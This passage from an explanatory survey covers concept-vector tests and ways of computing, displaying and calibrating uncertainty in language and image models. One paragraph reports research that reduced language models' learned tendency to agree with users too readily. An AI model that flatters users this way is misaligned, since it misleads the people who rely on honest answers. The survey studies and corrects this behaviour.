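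For RoBERTa, three ways of finding the directions gave about the same result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the method. For Llama, the small change could mean that the model hardly used the direction, or that other parts of the same activation carried the same information. The direction was removed at the last layer, so no later layer could have replaced the lost information.

Another test is to retrain a model so that it stops responding to a vector, and then check whether it stops responding to the concept itself. Pahde and colleagues did this with image classifiers that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. During retraining, they penalised

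$$\left(\nabla f \cdot v\right)^2,$$

the squared sensitivity of the output $f$ along the timestamp vector $v$. If $v$ had nothing to do with how the network used timestamps, the penalty should have made little difference to its reaction to them.

The share of VGG16's decision that a saliency method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but stayed between 54% and 60% with classifier vectors. On images that all carried a timestamp, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the difference of means and reached at most 60% with classifier vectors. But the difference of means also lowered its accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, perhaps because the vector contained something useful for diagnosis. When ResNet18 had learned to rely on the brightness of hand X-rays, a classifier vector corrected it more successfully than the difference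 of means did.

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied a similar idea to more recent models. Their penalty measures how the output responds when the concept changes, and the model can still represent the concept. In one experiment, every water bird in the training pictures appeared on water and every land bird on land, so a classifier could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With the penalty, the classifier reached the highest possible accuracy even on the hardest combination of bird and background. Testing on new combinations is a strong causal check, because a classifier that still relied on the background would get them wrong.

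They also used the method on language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which were learning from preference data to agree with users too readily. Penalising reliance on the agreement concept reduced this behaviour without changing the data, and the models kept their general abilities. Afterwards, a newly trained linear classifier could still detect the concept in the activations. The models therefore still represented agreement but relied on it less, which a display of concept scores alone would not have shown.

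For a generator, one could test a "smile" vector without any retraining. Take a smiling portrait with activation $h_A$ and a neutral one with activation $h_B$, and give the first the second's amount of "smile":

$$h' = h_A + \left(w\cdot h_B - w\cdot h_A\right)s,$$

where $w$ is the reading direction, $s$ is the writing direction and $w \cdot s = 1$. The new activation has exactly the neutral portrait's score along $w$, so at least the amount of "smile" is one that the model produces on its own. If the smile disappears in most portraits, and an equally large swap along the vector for "glasses" leaves it in place, the model probably relies on the direction to draw smiles.

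## How is a generative model's uncertainty computed and drawn?

A "low confidence" label on a model's output can mean that several good outputs were possible, that a claim may be false, or that the model has learned too little about this kind of input. *MAR-MAER* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives the example prompt "a feeling of nostalgia", which many different pictures would suit, so variety is harmless there. When a language model writes the year of an obscure treaty, the reader needs to know whether the year is right. An image generator trained on no photos of a particular politician can only produce a made-up face.

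Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) calls uncertainty aleatoric when one prompt can lead to several different concepts. If a user mistypes "fish" as "fis", the picture may show a fish or a fist, and more training wouldn't reveal which one the user meant. The paper calls uncertainty epistemic when the model lacks knowledge of something in the prompt, such as what the Japanese politician Kishida Fumio looks like.

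Neither kind of uncertainty measures whether an output is true. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of a popular myth may repeat it with very little uncertainty of either kind. A single probability also can't show the source of the uncertainty. If a model gives the token "1848" a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 may belong to another year or to a different way of phrasing the sentence.

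### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest score for a language model is the probability it gave to the token that appears in the text. Entropy describes the whole list of candidates instead:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

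Token probability and entropy can conflict. If two candidate words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever one the sampler draws. If it draws the less likely word, a display of token probability will mark that word as very uncertain, even though the model gave the other a probability of 0.9.

Many words consist of several tokens, so a designer who wants one score per word has to combine them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the log-probabilities of a word's $n$ pieces and define its uncertainty as

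$$u = 1-\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big).$$

Suppose a word has three pieces with probabilities 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99. Averaging their log-probabilities gives an uncertainty of 0.42. Adding them gives $1 - 0.2\times0.99\times0.99 = 0.80$, which is the chance that the model would not have written this exact word. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first piece, and averaging dilutes it with the two predictable pieces that follow.

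Averaging the log-probabilities of a word's pieces does, however, keep long words from looking doubtful just because they are long. If a word has six pieces with a probability of 0.95 each, its uncertainty is 0.26 if one adds the log-probabilities, but 0.05 if one averages them.

The dilution gets worse over a whole sentence. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (Park, Farooq and colleagues, 2025) scores a translation by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the reciprocal of perplexity, and also by their ordinary mean. Both averages usually fell between 0.7 and 0.9, which made them hard to interpret. If 49 tokens in a 50-token translation have a probability of 0.95 and one, perhaps a person's name, has 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.93 and the geometric mean is 0.87. Neither average gives a reader much reason to doubt the name.

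Park and colleagues suggest rescaling the token scores before averaging them, as they do for a third measure. There, they rescale the scores within each sentence so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This would spread the values out, but every sentence would then contain a token with a score of 0, even if the model had given every token in it a probability above 0.9.

### Comparing whole answers

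Token scores treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as three different outputs. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. As *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) describes it, one samples several answers, sorts them into groups $s$ with the same meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group:

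$$P(s) = \sum_{y \text{ means } s} P(y), \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_s P(s)\log P(s).$$

Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, and the first three mean Paris while the last means Lyon. The entropy over wordings is 1.21 nats. The two meanings have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which give an entropy of 0.20 nats, so most of the original uncertainty was about how to phrase the answer.

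The result depends on what sorts the answers into groups, usually another language model. If it wrongly puts the answer with probability 0.20 in its own group, the semantic entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69. The result also depends on the number of samples. If a model outputs Lyon 5% of the time, about 60% of ten-answer samples will not include Lyon, and a score based on counting those answers would then be zero.

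Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers agree, so it can't be used to determine which answer is true. If Lyon had a probability of 0.95 and Paris 0.05, the score would still be 0.20. Semantic entropy also rises when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name any French city and answers Paris half the time and Lyon half the time, its semantic entropy is 0.69 even though every answer is correct.

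*Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* shows this problem in language models that accept images. The researchers either blurred a picture or mixed up its background. Semantic entropy rose slightly in both cases, so it didn't distinguish a picture that was hard to see from a change that led the model to invent things. The paper's own score stayed steady under blur and rose sharply when the background changed.

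A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Villavicencio and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attach a percentage to its whole answer. They also had it split the answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. This method works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text, so a model can write "90%" after an answer that it would give in only half of all runs. The next section covers how well any of these scores track actual mistakes.

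Some newer language models start from masked text and fill it in over several denoising steps rather than writing from left to right, so a token's probability given only the text before it is no longer the natural uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) instead computes scores from the intermediate predictions and the order in which the model unmasks tokens.

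### Several samples or several models

The simplest method for images is to generate several from the same prompt and measure how much they differ. A common display colours each pixel by its variance across the samples. Franchi and colleagues warn that this can be misleading, because swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes the pixels greatly but still leaves a picture of a zebra. If half the samples have black stripes where the others have white, those pixels get the highest possible variance even though every sample shows a zebra.

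PUNC uses a language model that accepts images to caption the generated picture, then computes an uncertainty score from how well the caption matches the prompt. If the generator can't depict a particular politician, the caption may mention only "a man in a suit", and the missing name lowers the match. But a captioner that can't recognize the politician would write the same caption for a perfect portrait. The score therefore depends on both models, and the display can't show which one caused a poor match.

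Differences between samples also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, separate them by imagining many versions of the model, each with weights $\theta$ that fit the training data about equally well. For a single pixel $x$, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid\theta]\big).$$

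The first term is the average variance within each version, and the second is the disagreement between versions. Suppose two versions both draw a pixel with a variance of 0.04, but one averages 0.4 and the other 0.6. The total is $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$. Two versions that both average 0.5 with a variance of 0.05 have the same total but don't disagree. A heat map of the total would look the same in both cases.

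Training many versions of a large image generator separately is the most direct approach, but it is very expensive. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, make approximate versions from a model that is already trained:

1. Estimate how far each weight in the last layer could move before the training loss rises noticeably. This gives a bell curve around the trained weights, known as a Laplace approximation.
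2. Draw five sets of weights from it.
3. Generate an image with each set, using the same random noise every time.
4. Convert the images to CLIP features and measure how much these vary.

All five versions must start from the same noise, or the ambiguity of the prompt would raise the score too. With the prompt "fis" and one starting noise, all five may draw a fish, so the score is low even though a different noise would have produced a fist. Jazbec and colleagues use CLIP features because they found that scores based on pixel differences weren't informative. Franchi and colleagues distrust pixels for the same reason.

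Gupta and colleagues argue that varying only the last layer misses uncertainty that arises earlier in the network. Their method, FLARE, uses a random selection of weights from all layers. At every denoising step, it calculates how small changes in those weights would alter the noise estimate, and it carries the resulting uncertainty forward to the finished sample. In a small test, a diffusion model trained on nine clusters of points in a grid sometimes produced points in the gaps, where there were no training data. FLARE gave these points high uncertainty, while BayesDiff, an earlier last-layer method, and a last-layer version of FLARE both gave them low uncertainty. The main experiments used synthetic time series, so it is unclear how much including earlier layers matters for photographs.

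FLARE also simplifies how it carries uncertainty from step to step. A small change in one noisy state alters the network's next noise estimate, which can amplify or cancel the change, but FLARE's formula omits this effect.

These papers use "aleatoric" in slightly different senses. Gupta and colleagues treat the aleatoric part of a single step as the fresh noise that the sampler adds, which has the same size at every pixel whatever the prompt. A deterministic sampler would add no such noise, but the prompt "fis" would be just as ambiguous, because the starting noise would determine whether the picture showed a fish or a fist. A map labelled "aleatoric uncertainty" therefore needs a note on whether it shows the sampler's noise or the range of pictures that fit the prompt.

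All these methods can miss an error that every version of the model shares. If the captions in the training data mix up two politicians, five versions may all draw the same wrong man with low uncertainty.

### Intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time

The spread of a set of samples has no natural scale. A standard deviation of 4 grey levels might go with typical errors of 2 or of 20. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to turn such a score into an interval with a guarantee. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies it to fast MRI scans, where a model reconstructs an image from incomplete measurements. The usual procedure has four steps:

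1. Set aside $n$ cases that played no part in training and whose true values $y_i$ are known.
2. For each, divide the error by the uncertainty score: $r_i = |y_i-\hat y_i|/s_i$.
3. For 90% coverage, sort these ratios and take the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new case, report the interval $\hat y \pm q\,s$.

With 99 cases, $q$ is the 90th smallest ratio. If $q$ is 2.5, a pixel with a predicted value of 120 and a standard deviation of 4 gets the interval from 110 to 130. The guarantee holds because the new case's ratio is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 ratios, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $q$. The guarantee holds even if the score $s$ is poor, but the intervals will then be wide in the wrong places.

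This argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The condition can fail when the new case comes from a new scanner or a different group of patients.

The guarantee is also only an average. If 90% of an image is plain background with 95% coverage, and the other 10% is the edge of a tumour with 45% coverage, the average coverage is still 90%. The label "90% interval" would badly mislead a doctor who looks only at the edge.

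A small calibration set adds more uncertainty. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) tested the procedure on damaged pictures of handwritten digits, using 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. Before calibration, the model's sets of possible images were larger than necessary. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points depending on the cases chosen. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), which measures the shape of objects, has many more cases because it counts every pixel separately. But neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so a million pixels from ten images provide far less information than a million separate images would.

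The diffusion version in *Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds* (2025) generates several synthetic CT scans, takes a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, and then calibrates the bounds. This works because there is a real CT scan to compare with. The prompt "a cute and adorable bunny" has no single correct image, so there are no true pixel values for a conformal interval to cover.

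### Showing which pixels change together

Uncertainty intervals for single pixels don't show how the values of different pixels are related. Suppose a blurred portrait could show an open or a closed mouth. Each pixel of the mouth could be dark or light, so each gets a wide interval, and together these intervals also allow a mouth with a chequerboard pattern. *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems* (2023) argues that ignoring these relationships exaggerates the range of possible images.

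Its alternative is to generate many plausible restorations and apply PCA to them. In the simplest case, two pixels are either both +1 or both −1, with equal odds. Their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a variance of 2 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$. The first component tells the viewer that the pixels change together, which two separate intervals can't do. The display can then show the restored face beside versions shifted a little in each direction along a component. In *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023), such components changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open.

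It isn't always necessary to generate many images first, because a good denoiser already contains information about the spread. The earlier example of a pixel whose true value is +1 or −1 had the best prediction $\tanh(x/s^2)$. Multiplying the slope of this curve by the noise variance $s^2$ gives

$$1-\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right),$$

which is exactly the variance of the pixel's true value. At $x = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.79. A third option, from *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (2023), is a network that outputs the main components directly along with the restored image.

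But a component is a straight line, and the plausible images may not lie along one. If a blurred shape is either a cat or a dog, the line between the two images passes through an overlay of both, like the overlapping answers in the video model described earlier. A slider along that line would suggest a continuous range of animals when only two are plausible.

### How cut-offs change the message

Once a score exists, the designer has to turn it into colours. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, describe a web tool that helps auditors without programming skills check language models. It colours each token according to its probability:

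| Probability of the token | Colour | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Dark green | Very high |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Light green | High |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Yellow | Medium |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Orange | Low |
| Below 0.2 | Red | Very low |

Bands like these are easy to read, but they exaggerate small differences across a boundary and hide larger ones within a band. Tokens at 0.59 and 0.61 get different colours, while tokens at 0.61 and 0.79 look the same. In the earlier example, "sofa" would appear in yellow as "Medium" confidence, but its probability was 48% only because "couch" had 47%.

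How a tool combines tokens can also change the colour. In the word with pieces at 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99, LLM-FACETS would colour the first piece orange and the other two dark green. If it coloured whole words, this word would be yellow if the tool averaged the log-probabilities (0.58) and red if it added them (0.196).

Lucas and colleagues write that the colours let auditors see immediately when a model is "guessing", which is too strong a claim for cases like "sofa". People also easily lose track of the colour bands. In their own example, Lucas and colleagues assign everything below 0.4 to the "orange tier", although the tool colours half of that range red.

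*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for reading two models' answers side by side. The tool leaves tokens above a probability of about 70% unhighlighted and shades the background of the rest continuously from pale yellow through orange to deep red as probability falls. A token at 0.65 is light green and "High" in LLM-FACETS, but in LLMbench it is yellow and counts as a "fork", a place where the text could have gone another way. An auditor using LLM-FACETS would probably pass over a token that a literary scholar using LLMbench would examine.

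Other designs give the reader more control over what is shown. Villavicencio and colleagues shade more uncertain words a darker red, and a slider sets the uncertainty level above which words are highlighted. Hovering over a word shows its exact value. LLM-FACETS also shows the leading alternatives, which is much more useful than the number alone, because a reader who sees "couch" beside "sofa" can tell at once why the probability is low.

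Villavicencio and colleagues also draw a bar for the whole answer and a diagram that shows its arguments as linked boxes. Both use the model's stated percentages, while the red words use token probabilities. A bar at 20% and a word at 0.42 are therefore not on the same scale, though a reader could easily mistake one for a detail of the other.

Heat maps for images also need a cut-off. If the software stretches the colours to fit each picture, the most uncertain pixel is always bright red, even when its standard deviation is only one grey level. A fixed scale avoids this and lets readers compare pictures.

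### Curves, pixel maps and terrain

LLMbench has several views of the same token data. One draws entropy as a curve along the text. Another shrinks each token to a coloured cell, so that a whole answer fits in a small grid and clusters of red stand out. A third draws entropy as a three-dimensional landscape that the user can rotate, with labels on the five highest peaks. A tall peak can hide what is behind it, so the curve is safer for comparing heights.

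The heights can also understate the entropy. Berry's main example compares how Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, older models from Google and OpenAI, answer a question about an essay by Italo Calvino. At Gemini's 26th token, the tool gives an entropy of 2.315 bits. It lists five candidates with probabilities between 11.76% and 15.11%, which leaves about 35% of the probability on unlisted tokens. Ignoring those tokens and rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1 gives 2.315 bits, but the full entropy must be at least 2.99 bits.

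A score calculated from five candidates can't exceed $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, so this position is already close to the maximum height. Five candidates with 20% each would reach that maximum, and so would five with 2% each, even though the other 90% would then be spread over at least 45 more tokens and the true entropy would be at least 5.6 bits. The landscape therefore flattens the positions where the model had the most options.

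The counts on LLMbench's buttons also need careful reading. "Uncertain" is meant to take users to the positions with the highest entropy, but its count of 399 equals the number of tokens in Gemini's answer, which suggests that it includes every position. "Diverge" counts the positions where the two models chose different tokens, and it shows 281 of the at most 287 positions that both answers have. The count is high mostly because the answers are misaligned. One extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical sentences could differ at almost every position. Berry acknowledges that the 26th token falls at a different point in each model's argument, and that the models split words differently.

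For longer passages, the tool colours each sentence by its average entropy, which can hide a doubtful fact among predictable words. A ten-token sentence with 2 bits of entropy at the year and 0 elsewhere averages 0.2 bits. A vague sentence with 0.5 bits at every token gets a stronger colour, even if each of its possible wordings would be true. In one answer that Berry analysed, the token with the highest entropy was "the".

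LLMbench can also repeat a prompt or change it slightly. Five identical requests to Gemini gave answers that shared 42.4% of their words on average. Adding a full stop to the prompt gave 33% overlap with the original answer, and adding "step by step" gave 41%. Berry uses the changed prompts to test how sensitive the model is to phrasing. If both tests measure overlap in the same way, most of the difference would have appeared without any change to the prompt, so the phrasing test needs the repeated runs as a control.

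Berry writes that high entropy may come from a point where the argument could really go in different directions, a habit of phrasing or a choice between near-synonyms, and the reader has to work out which. He doesn't claim that the colours measure doubt about facts.

### Which models still return token probabilities?

Displays like LLM-FACETS and LLMbench need a provider that returns token probabilities along with the text. Lucas and colleagues name OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that do this. Berry found usable data for OpenAI's models, Gemini 2.0 and later, and some open models on other companies' servers, but none for Anthropic's Claude.

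Developers' posts on the companies' forums report important exceptions that these lists omit. One contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that no OpenAI reasoning model (one that produces a chain of thought before answering) has returned token probabilities since o1-preview. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. A later post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that GPT-5.4 returned probabilities with 20 alternatives per token.

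Access to token probabilities from Google's models seems to have narrowed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the same request worked with 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 worked until the day of the post, then failed with an error. These are users' reports, not official policy, and access may have changed since, but they show that an uncertainty display can suddenly stop working for reasons unrelated to its design.

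Even if reasoning models returned probabilities for their final answers, the colours could be misleading. Suppose a model's chain of thought compares two dates and concludes that the answer is 1848. The final answer is generated from text that already contains this conclusion, so "1848" may have a probability of 0.99 and appear in dark green. Another run might conclude 1849 and give that year a probability of 0.99 too. Repeating the whole process and comparing the answers would reveal the disagreement. This requires only the text, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Developers who run an open model on their own computer can read the probability of every token, including those in the chain of thought.

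## Does the uncertainty on display match how often the model is wrong?

A display can report a model's probabilities exactly and still mislead readers about how often the model is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 historical dates, each with a probability of 0.95, and a tool colours them all dark green. If only 70 of the dates are right, the colours are faithful to the model, but a reader who takes dark green to mean "almost certainly right" will believe 30 wrong ones. Conversely, a tool that ignored the model and printed "70%" beside every date would match the share of correct dates, but it would not show the model's own probabilities.

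### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if a share $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that measuring this takes only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. A reliability diagram sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

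Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
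| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The ECE is $0.5\times0.1 + 0.3\times0 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.07$. If we put all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.76 and the accuracy is 0.73, so the ECE falls to 0.03. The model looks better calibrated only because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel within the wider bin.

Calibration is a property of many answers, so we can infer little from it about any single answer. A model might display 80% confidence in every answer but be right on 95% of questions about capitals and 65% of questions about treaties. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would be perfectly calibrated, even though 80% is too low for the questions about capitals and too high for those about treaties.

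That model's scores also don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer gets the same score. AUROC measures how well scores make this distinction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every score would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same.

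A third measure, the Brier score, is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's stated probability of being right and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

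Developers rarely publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers.

### Token probabilities before and after chat training

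A base model has only learned to predict what comes next in a passage. If it is calibrated and gives "sofa" a probability of 48%, then "sofa" comes next in about 48% of similar passages. As with the popular myth mentioned earlier, this probability doesn't measure whether a statement is true. In a multiple-choice test, the next token is the letter of the answer, so the model's probability can be checked against the answer key. Many calibration studies use such tests for this reason.

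Early results for GPT-4 looked good. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. But according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. In this training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they preferred.

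Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The chat versions were more accurate, but their average ECE was 0.22 in their usual chat format, compared with 0.06 for the base versions. Most of this increase came from the training, since the chat versions still averaged 0.19 without the chat format.

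The ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's chat version answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.42 means that it was practically certain of every answer. A display based on its token probabilities would show all its answers in dark green, including the wrong ones.

The paper describes calculating ECE from the probabilities of all four options, but Gemma's reported ECE doesn't fit that method. If a model puts all its probability on one option and is wrong 42% of the time, the gap between probability and accuracy is 0.42 for the chosen options and 0.14 for the others. Chosen options make up a quarter of the total, so the ECE would be only 0.21. The published figures seem to cover only the chosen answer, which is also what most readers would want to know.

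The six-model comparison doesn't separate human feedback from the other stages of chat training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other, was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the older finding, though only for one family of models and with a measure based on sampled answers, not token probabilities.

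Comparing colours between models is also risky. Park and colleagues, whose tool colours translated words by probability, found that average probabilities rose roughly in line with standard measures of translation quality, and they take this as support for their scores. However, the medium-sized translation model was at least as confident as the largest one, although larger models typically scored better on the quality measures. A linear relationship also doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, so that words with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

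### When sampled answers agree

Counting how often a model gives the same answer works for open questions too. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions.

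Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. This is surprising, because nobody had trained them to know how often they were right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from the way base models learn. Suppose there are two possible answers, and whenever a model puts 70% on its favourite, the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is

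$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

If an overconfident model that is right 60% of the time lowered its confidence to 60%, its loss would fall to about 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how its answers will be distributed. Part of this argument has been proved, and weaker theorems and experiments support the rest. The argument doesn't apply to preference training, which minimises a different quantity, and many of the chat models tested were overconfident.

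The argument also fails when a model has to work out the answer in a chain of thought, because the model usually can't predict the result in advance. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when only a weak plurality of runs agreed on it. Chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on primary-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A label such as "6 of 10 runs agree" can therefore mean a nearly certain answer on one set of problems and a doubtful one on another.

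Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. It isn't a probability, so it must be converted into one before it can be calibrated. Studies usually test instead how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and found AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, 0.82 for Ministral 8B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B.

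Other results are less encouraging. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which tests compressed models that run on a user's own device, reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.89 with Qwen2.5 3B but only 0.69 with Llama 3.2 3B, also on TriviaQA. The Llama figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.86, because the model got only 12 of 200 questions right. A score based on shared wording, which takes much less compute, did about as well as semantic entropy on both models. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, little better than chance, though the paper is promoting a rival method.

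Phillips and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so its entropy was close to zero. A display would show these answers as certain, and no entropy cut-off could separate them from the many right answers that also had near-zero entropy. The researchers also tried to limit errors to at most 15% of the displayed answers for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy alone, they could do this only by withholding nearly all the answers. Adding a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's activations helped, but training it requires examples with known answers.

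### How accurate are stated percentages?

Researchers can test commercial models by asking them for their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to give probabilities for their answers to several sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from a law-school exam, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

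A model whose stated confidence is 80% on every question will be overconfident where its accuracy is 60% and underconfident where it is 95%, so this pattern can appear without any special bias about hard questions. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about people, whose confidence also changes less than their accuracy.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always said "25%" would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose score of 0.367 is what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was wrong 36.7% of the time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

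The conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated has weak support at the top of the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, and its Brier score matched that of the supposedly better-calibrated Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so comparing calibration alone would require another measure.

One group of questions asked for facts that no model could be expected to have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models gave 25% confidence, the chance rate with four options, but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. The most likely explanation may be that one of the four options was more plausible than the others, in which case 25% was slightly too low even for a guess.

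### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models generally state their confidence more accurately than models that answer directly. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings, including on knowledge questions where reasoning hardly changed their accuracy.

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models in a test where the correct probability is known. Their test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the age at death. The model then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which is compared with the correct probability from official US life tables. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models, although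 their guesses were almost equally good. For the narrowest range, the models overall gave a probability of 34.2%, when the true probability was only 9.6%.

But LifeEval may overstate how well calibrated reasoning models are in general, because a model that roughly recalls the life tables can calculate the probability step by step, whereas it has no similar way to calculate whether it has recalled a treaty's date correctly.

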